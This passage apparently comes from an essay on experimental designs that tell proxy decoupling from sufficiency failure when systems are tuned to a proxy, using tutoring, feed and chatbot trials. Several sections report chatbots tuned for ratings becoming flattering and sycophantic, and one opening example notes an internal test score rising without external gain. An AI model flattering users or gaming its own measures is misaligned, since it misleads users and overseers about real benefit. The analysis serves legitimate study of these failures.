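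*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes the same problem in an automated system for improving the training of a language model, although both of the system's measures were test scores rather than human outcomes. Some changes to the training pushed an internal score to record highs while an external score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The model might have become better only at the internal test. The paper's explanation is that the skill easiest to improve was "no longer the causal bottleneck", so the model needed something else. The flat external score fits both explanations, and choosing between them required comparing several kinds of change.

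### The difference as a prediction

Let Y(s, x) be the average outcome when the optimisation strength is s and people have an amount x of some other input. Each can be low (0) or high (1). The effect of tuning harder is

T(x) = Y(1, x) − Y(0, x).

If tuning harder raises the proxy at both levels of x, the two failures make different predictions:

- In proxy decoupling, T(0) ≤ 0 and T(1) ≤ 0. Harder tuning does no good even when people have the other input.
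- In sufficiency failure, T(0) ≈ 0 and T(1) > 0. Harder tuning achieves little by itself but helps once people have the other input.

An ordinary trial leaves x as it is, usually low, and so measures only T(0). If T(0) is about zero, either failure could be the cause. Classifying in more detail how the outcome changes does not help. Majka and El-Mhamdi call Goodhart's law "weak" when the outcome stalls below its maximum as selection tightens, and "strong" when it falls to its minimum. A stall counts as weak whether the exercises have become useless or the pupils cannot read the exam questions.

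### A two-by-two experiment

In the tutoring example, the proxy is the number of exercises completed, the outcome is an exam score out of 100, and the missing input is reading lessons. Experimenters could randomly assign each pupil to a weakly or strongly tuned program and, separately, to reading lessons or none. An experiment that combines treatments in this way is called *factorial*. These invented results show what each failure would look like:

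| | Weak tuning | Strong tuning | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling, no lessons | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Decoupling, lessons | 56 | 50 | −6 |
| Sufficiency failure, no lessons | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Sufficiency failure, lessons | 53 | 60 | +7 |
| Mixed, no lessons | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Mixed, lessons | 54 | 57 | +3 |

In the decoupling case, strong tuning lowers scores by 6 points with or without lessons. Pupils who get lessons score 56 with weak tuning and 50 with strong tuning. A school that already used the strongly tuned program and then added lessons might still think the lessons had fixed the program, because scores would recover from 44 to 50.

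In the sufficiency case, strong tuning gains 7 points for pupils who can read the questions and nothing for pupils who cannot. Tuning the program less strongly would not help either group.

The mixed case could arise if strong tuning fills the program with repetitive exercises that lower every pupil's score by 6 points, while the extra practice adds 9 points for pupils who can read well. Without lessons, the results are identical to those for decoupling, so an experiment that never supplied the lessons would not detect the benefit. The school should supply the lessons and ask for a better target. If a new target kept the useful practice and dropped the repetition, pupils with lessons could score 63.

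The difference between the two effects of tuning, T(1) − T(0), is the *interaction*. It is 0 for decoupling, 7 for sufficiency failure and 9 for the mixed case. An interaction alone does not establish sufficiency failure, so the tester also has to check whether tuning helps the pupils who have lessons. If strong tuning lowered the outcome by 10 points without lessons and by 2 points with them, the interaction would be 8, but tuning would still do harm in both rows.

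A flat result in both rows is harder to interpret than a gain, because the experimenters may have supplied the wrong input. Perhaps the pupils could read well but were too hungry to concentrate. The experiment would then rule out reading as the missing input without establishing decoupling. Testing many candidate inputs at once soon becomes impractical. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, point out that six factors would produce 64 groups, and that testing many interactions makes false positives more likely. They also advise against including people experimenters can assign to only one of the treatments. Pupils who already have reading lessons at home, for example, cannot contribute to the comparison.

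Ecologists use the same design to find out what limits the growth of algae. They add nitrogen, phosphorus or both to lake water and measure the chlorophyll. *Seasonal Patterns of Nitrogen and Phosphorus Limitation in Four German Lakes* classifies a response that occurs only when both nutrients are added as "simultaneous co-limitation". In that case, separate trials of nitrogen and phosphorus would show no effect. Similarly, a tutoring program and reading lessons could each fail alone but succeed when combined.

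### Bonuses and grants in Tanzanian schools

*Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which something close to this happened. Tanzanian schools were assigned to receive grants, teacher bonuses based on pupils' test scores, both, or neither. The bonuses directed teaching towards a proxy, test scores, and the grants supplied another input.

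After two years, grants alone had not raised test scores. Bonuses alone raised scores only on the high-stakes tests that determined the bonuses, according to J-PAL's *More School Resources, Better Teacher Incentives, or Both to Improve Student Learning*. In schools with both, pupils improved substantially on those tests and on a separate test. Mbiti and colleagues found that the joint effect was significantly larger than the sum of the separate effects.

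A researcher who had tested only the bonuses would have seen the proxy rise without a clear gain on the other test, and would probably have concluded that teachers were teaching to the test. Sufficiency failure is the better explanation, because bonuses did raise learning in the schools with both programmes, where teachers had more resources. The evidence is incomplete, since pupils in the grant-only schools did not sit the high-stakes tests, and the experiment may have missed a small benefit of bonuses on the separate test. But it did test all four combinations of bonuses and grants, and none of the trials of feeds and chatbots described so far did the same with a plausible missing input.

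### Equalising time

Strong tuning can also lower the outcome by taking up people's time, which is a side-route harm if they value what they watch but sleep less because of it. An extra arm can help separate this from decoupling. Suppose viewers with a weakly tuned feed watch for 60 minutes an evening and score 50 for well-being the next day, while viewers with a strongly tuned feed watch for 90 minutes and score 44. In the extra arm, viewers get the strongly tuned feed, but it stops after 60 minutes.

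If they score 50, the extra half-hour accounts for all of the damage. If they score 44, the content accounts for all of it, because they lost 6 points without watching for longer. A score of 47 would suggest that each accounts for half.

The stop may itself affect people, since some will be annoyed when the feed cuts out and others may be grateful. The weakly tuned feed therefore needs an arm with the same stop. It is also better to base each person's limit on how much they watched before the experiment, because a 60-minute limit would barely affect someone who usually watches for 20.

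A score of 50 would still not prove that the harm came from lost sleep. The clips could also have been hard to stop watching, even for people who had had enough. That would be decoupling, because minutes watched would no longer indicate value, and stopping the feed after an hour would prevent that too. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by closing the feed at 11 p.m. and letting people watch as much as they like earlier in the day. If people still watch for 90 minutes and their well-being recovers, late nights were probably the problem.

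Some trials give every group the same usage time. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people talked to warm and cold chatbots for the same five to ten minutes a day, so differences between the groups came mostly from what the chatbots wrote. But fixing the time also means the trial cannot detect the harm that Kirk and colleagues consider most plausible for heavy users, that chatbots crowd out healthier activities. A parallel trial that let people talk for as long as they liked would show whether warmth leads them to talk for longer and whether the extra time harms them.

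### Testing several strengths

A *dose-response* experiment assigns people to several strengths and plots the average outcome for each, which can reveal a peak that a comparison of two strengths would miss. Researchers should first check that the doses work as intended. Kirk and colleagues had 297 people evaluate their chatbots before the main trial, and found that perceived warmth rose steadily with the setting while the text remained coherent.

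While the input is missing, decoupling produces a curve that peaks and then falls, or is flat or falling throughout, whereas sufficiency failure produces one that levels off. If the experimenters then supply the input, the two curves should differ more. In the simplest kind of decoupling, the whole curve moves up and the peak stays where it was. In sufficiency failure, the curve keeps rising past the point where it had levelled off.

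Researchers often look for a peak by fitting a quadratic curve, which is a poor way to tell a peak from a plateau. Suppose that an experiment with five strengths and equal numbers of people at each gives these averages:

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured outcome | 40 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Quadratic fit | 40.6 | 46.7 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 49.4 |

The outcome levels off and never falls. But a quadratic curve cannot stay flat, so the fitted curve peaks just before strength 3 and then declines. An analyst who trusted that curve would report decoupling and recommend less tuning, even though the plateau could mean that people need something else.

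*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) found this problem in a study of AI use, in which employees reported how much they used AI and their supervisors rated their creativity. The original paper fitted a quadratic curve and concluded that creativity peaked at moderate use. But 38% of the employees were near the bottom of the seven-point scale for AI use, and fewer than 10% were near the top. The curve bent downwards at high use mainly because creativity rose steeply among people who used AI very little. When Simonsohn left those people out, the peak disappeared.

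A better check is the two-lines test, described in an earlier post on Data Colada, where Simonsohn blogs. The test fits one straight line to the low values and another to the high values. It finds a peak only if the first line rises significantly and the second falls significantly. In the creativity data, it found no significant peak (p = 0.81). In the table above, the second line would be flat.

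In an experiment, the most direct evidence of a peak is that people at the highest strength do significantly worse than people at a middle one. Because chance affects which strength looks best, experimenters should repeat that comparison with new participants. If the two groups do not differ significantly, an equivalence test can show whether the curve has levelled off or the experiment was too small to detect a fall.

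### How many people it takes

Interactions are expensive to detect. If N people are divided equally among the four groups and σ is the SD of the outcome, the standard errors are

effect of tuning, averaged over both rows: 2σ/√N

interaction: 4σ/√N.

The error doubles because the interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on half the people. Halving an error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times the sample. The experiment needs about 8,700 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 0.06 SD, the size of the Facebook deactivation result, and about 35,000 for the same chance of detecting an interaction of that size.

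The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that interactions are typically smaller than main effects, perhaps half the size, which raises the factor from 4 to 16. But the factor depends on the pattern of effects:

| Effect without input | Effect with input | Average effect | Interaction | People needed for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
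| 0.045 SD | 0.075 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.03 SD | 139,000 |
| 0.03 SD | 0.09 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.06 SD | 35,000 |
| 0 | 0.12 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.12 SD | 8,700 |

The last row shows pure sufficiency failure, where the interaction is no harder to detect than the average effect. This depends on people receiving the input they were assigned. If only half of the pupils assigned to reading lessons attend them, the interaction shrinks by half and the experiment needs four times as many people to detect it.

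Large interactions can show up in small trials. In *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, Montgomery, Peters and Little describe one that gave 212 patients with high blood pressure an individual decision analysis, a video and leaflet, both, or neither.

Average scores for uncertainty about treatment were 44 with neither aid, 33 with the video and leaflet, 28 with the decision analysis and 27 with both. Either aid helped on its own, but adding the other helped little more. The adjusted interaction was 12 points, or roughly three quarters of an SD, more than ten times the size of the Facebook effect. An experiment with as many people as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge (9,386), split evenly into four groups with no dropout, could detect an interaction of about 0.12 SD.

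Small samples are especially misleading here because the simplest kind of decoupling predicts no interaction. An experiment that is too small will usually find no significant interaction either, which a careless analyst could mistake for support for decoupling. Montgomery and colleagues warn that a high p-value for an interaction most likely reflects a lack of data. Small samples can also make an interaction look too large. If an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the main effect and the interaction is half as large, it has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Gelman calculates that statistically significant estimates of the interaction would then be more than three times too high on average.

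Surveying people beforehand could again roughly halve the number of people needed. Testers can also compare more extreme strengths, provided a company might really use the strongest setting.

### Why mediation analysis is weaker

*Mediation analysis* seems to offer a cheaper answer, because it needs only an ordinary two-group experiment. It divides the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through a measured variable, here the proxy, and a part that does not. The usual method fits two regressions:

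outcome = a + c × treatment

outcome = a′ + b × proxy + c′ × treatment.

The analyst takes c′ as the system's direct effect on the outcome and c − c′ as the part that passes through the proxy. A negative c′ would suggest that the system harms the outcome by a route other than the proxy, and a b near zero would suggest that the proxy is no longer linked to the outcome.

The experimenters randomised the treatment but not the proxy. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains that each person's score on the intermediate variable is their own response to the treatment, so random assignment does not balance the other causes of that score. Anything that affects both the proxy and the outcome will distort the split.

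The earlier example of busy and free evenings shows how badly. There, a new ranking gave everybody one more hour of viewing and, through it, one more point of satisfaction. If busy and free viewers are equally numerous, the second regression fits the example's scores perfectly:

score = 1 + 3 × hours − 2 × new ranking.

Using mediation analysis, the analyst would report that the new ranking adds three points through extra viewing and takes away two by some other path. The ranking actually adds one point through viewing and takes away nothing, so the reported harm does not exist.

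*Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) explains the reason with a calculus course in which a random half of the students take weekly quizzes. If two students study for the same number of hours and only one has quizzes, the other probably likes maths more, and so will probably get a better grade. Comparing students with equal hours therefore makes quizzes look harmful. In Simonsohn's simulated data, none of the quizzes' effect comes through hours of study, but the analysis attributes all of it to them. Adding participants would not reduce the bias, because it does not come from chance.

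Analysts can adjust for the shared causes they have measured and calculate how strong an unmeasured one would have to be to change the result. But a feed's users differ in sleep, mood, work and company, and nobody records all of these. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends addressing this problem through the design of the experiment instead. The equal-time arm is an example, since the experimenters themselves change how long people watch.

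*Principal stratification* avoids one of these problems by sorting people according to how their proxy would respond to each version of a system. Some viewers would watch for longer with strong tuning, and others would watch for the same time with either version. These types exist before the experiment begins, so comparing the two versions within one type is a fair test. If strong tuning lowered satisfaction among people whose viewing time would not change, extra minutes could not be the cause. Nobody can be observed under both versions at once, so analysts have to infer the types from assumptions, such as that strong tuning never makes anyone watch less. The method also cannot separate the effects of time and content among people for whom both change.

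### Classifying the results so far

None of the trials of feeds and chatbots varied both the tuning and a plausible missing input, so most of their results remain undetermined. In the table, "decoupling" means that the proxy rose and the outcome fell under the conditions tested. Supplying another input might show that some of these cases are mixed.

| Result | Classification | What would settle it |
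|---|---|---|
| Better mood after leaving Facebook | Undetermined | An arm with the same Facebook and less weight on engagement |
| Less time but unchanged attitudes with chronological feeds | Undetermined | An arm with the usual ranking and only the engagement weight lowered |
| Engagement ranking on Twitter (Milli and colleagues) | Decoupling for political tweets | Live feeds with several engagement weights, and a survey a month later |
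| Five new rankings (Stray and colleagues) | Undetermined | An arm with less weight on engagement, on phones as well as computers |
| More late-night use after sleep reminders | Undetermined, possibly side-route harm | Sleep records, and an arm in which the feed closes at night |
| Higher ratings but fewer apologies with flattering replies | Decoupling | Chatbots trained with more and less weight on ratings |
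| Lower social satisfaction after three weeks of flattery | Undetermined, possibly side-route harm | An arm with flattery only on topics unrelated to other people |
| Warmer chatbots, with no gain in health (Kirk and colleagues) | Undetermined | Arms with and without help in meeting people |
| Advice that people followed without feeling better | Undetermined | Arms with and without practical help in following the advice |
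| Better practice but worse exams with a plain chatbot | Decoupling | Arms with and without a required attempt before asking for help |
| Better practice but unchanged exams with a tutoring chatbot | Undetermined | Arms with and without further practice unaided |
| A health score that predicted cost | Undetermined | Random assignment to selection by cost or by health, with later health measured |
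| Facebook's 2018 ranking change | Decoupling for content quality, undetermined for well-being | Whole communities with the old and new scores |
| Teacher bonuses in Tanzania (Mbiti and colleagues) | Sufficiency failure | The experiment already had the necessary arms |

The two chatbot results that count as decoupling do so only if tuning for ratings or practice scores would produce the behaviour that the experimenters chose. OpenAI's account of its flattering update makes this believable for ratings. For practice scores it is a guess, although a program that gives away answers would obviously raise those scores.

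Three weeks of flattery from a chatbot is hard to classify because people valued the conversations. If they became less satisfied with their friends because the chatbot had raised their standards, ratings of the chatbot could not have measured that harm. In that case, flattery about a spreadsheet should do less harm than flattery about a quarrel, so the table includes that proposed comparison.

The tutoring chatbot could be a case of sufficiency failure. Perhaps students remember nothing from the hints by the time of the exam, or the hints help only students who also work through problems alone. Students seem to differ in whether they do this work themselves. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey of science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. An experiment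 would have to assign the unaided work at random, because students who choose it are probably already more motivated.

Kirk and colleagues ran a factorial trial that randomly varied the chatbot's warmth, the topic of conversation and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Memory had no effect on health on average. If a lack of memory stopped warmth from helping, warmth would have a larger effect among people whose chatbot had a memory, so the test is to compare the effect of warmth with and without memory. The trial also shows how much the choice of proxy matters. People found the warm chatbots more engaging but not more helpful (the difference in helpfulness was 0.2 points out of 100, 95% interval −1.9 to 2.3), so a developer who tuned for helpfulness ratings would have had no reason to increase warmth.

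A longer trial is not the most obvious need for the five new rankings. Stray and colleagues think participants had three to four months to adjust, which may be long enough for their habits to settle.

Sometimes the two can't be told apart because nobody has defined a better outcome. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a decision about donating money with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups, so the higher ratings did not come with more influence, but it is unclear whether a good adviser would have changed the donations. Adding another group to the experiment could not classify this result until somebody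 decides what a better decision would be.

### Does the distinction collapse?

A critic could object that sufficiency failure is just a form of decoupling. On this view, the tutoring program failed because its objective counted exercises and left out reading. If its makers had tuned it for exam scores, it would have taught reading too. In the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a proxy does harm by omitting things that people care about. Any missing input can be described as one more omission, so the remedy would always be a better objective.

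The objection that both problems are cases of an incomplete objective is partly right. The makers of the tutoring program could add reading exercises, and for them the remedy in both cases is to change what the program rewards. But the changes differ. In sufficiency failure, they should keep rewarding arithmetic exercises and add reading, because pupils who can read gain 7 points from the arithmetic exercises. In decoupling, they should reward the arithmetic exercises less or replace them, because pupils lose 6 points under strong tuning even when they have lessons.

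Many missing inputs are also beyond the system's control. The owner of a video feed could add good housing to its objective, but ranking videos differently would not repair a damp flat. Someone else has to provide the input, so an evaluator who blames only the objective would direct the complaint to the wrong party.

The case is harder when the tuning itself causes the shortage. Suppose pupils read for half an hour a day until the program, tuned to maximise exercises, takes up that time. This should count as decoupling because the tuning caused the loss, even though restoring the reading would raise the pupils' scores. An omitted attribute falls to its minimum in the same way in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

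In the two-by-two experiment, this can look like sufficiency failure or a mixed case, because reading lessons would make up for the reading that the program had taken away. To tell them apart, experimenters need to measure how much pupils read in the two groups without lessons. If pupils read equally little with weak and strong tuning, the shortage was there already. If they read less with strong tuning, the program is causing it, and the school should limit the program's hours before paying for lessons.
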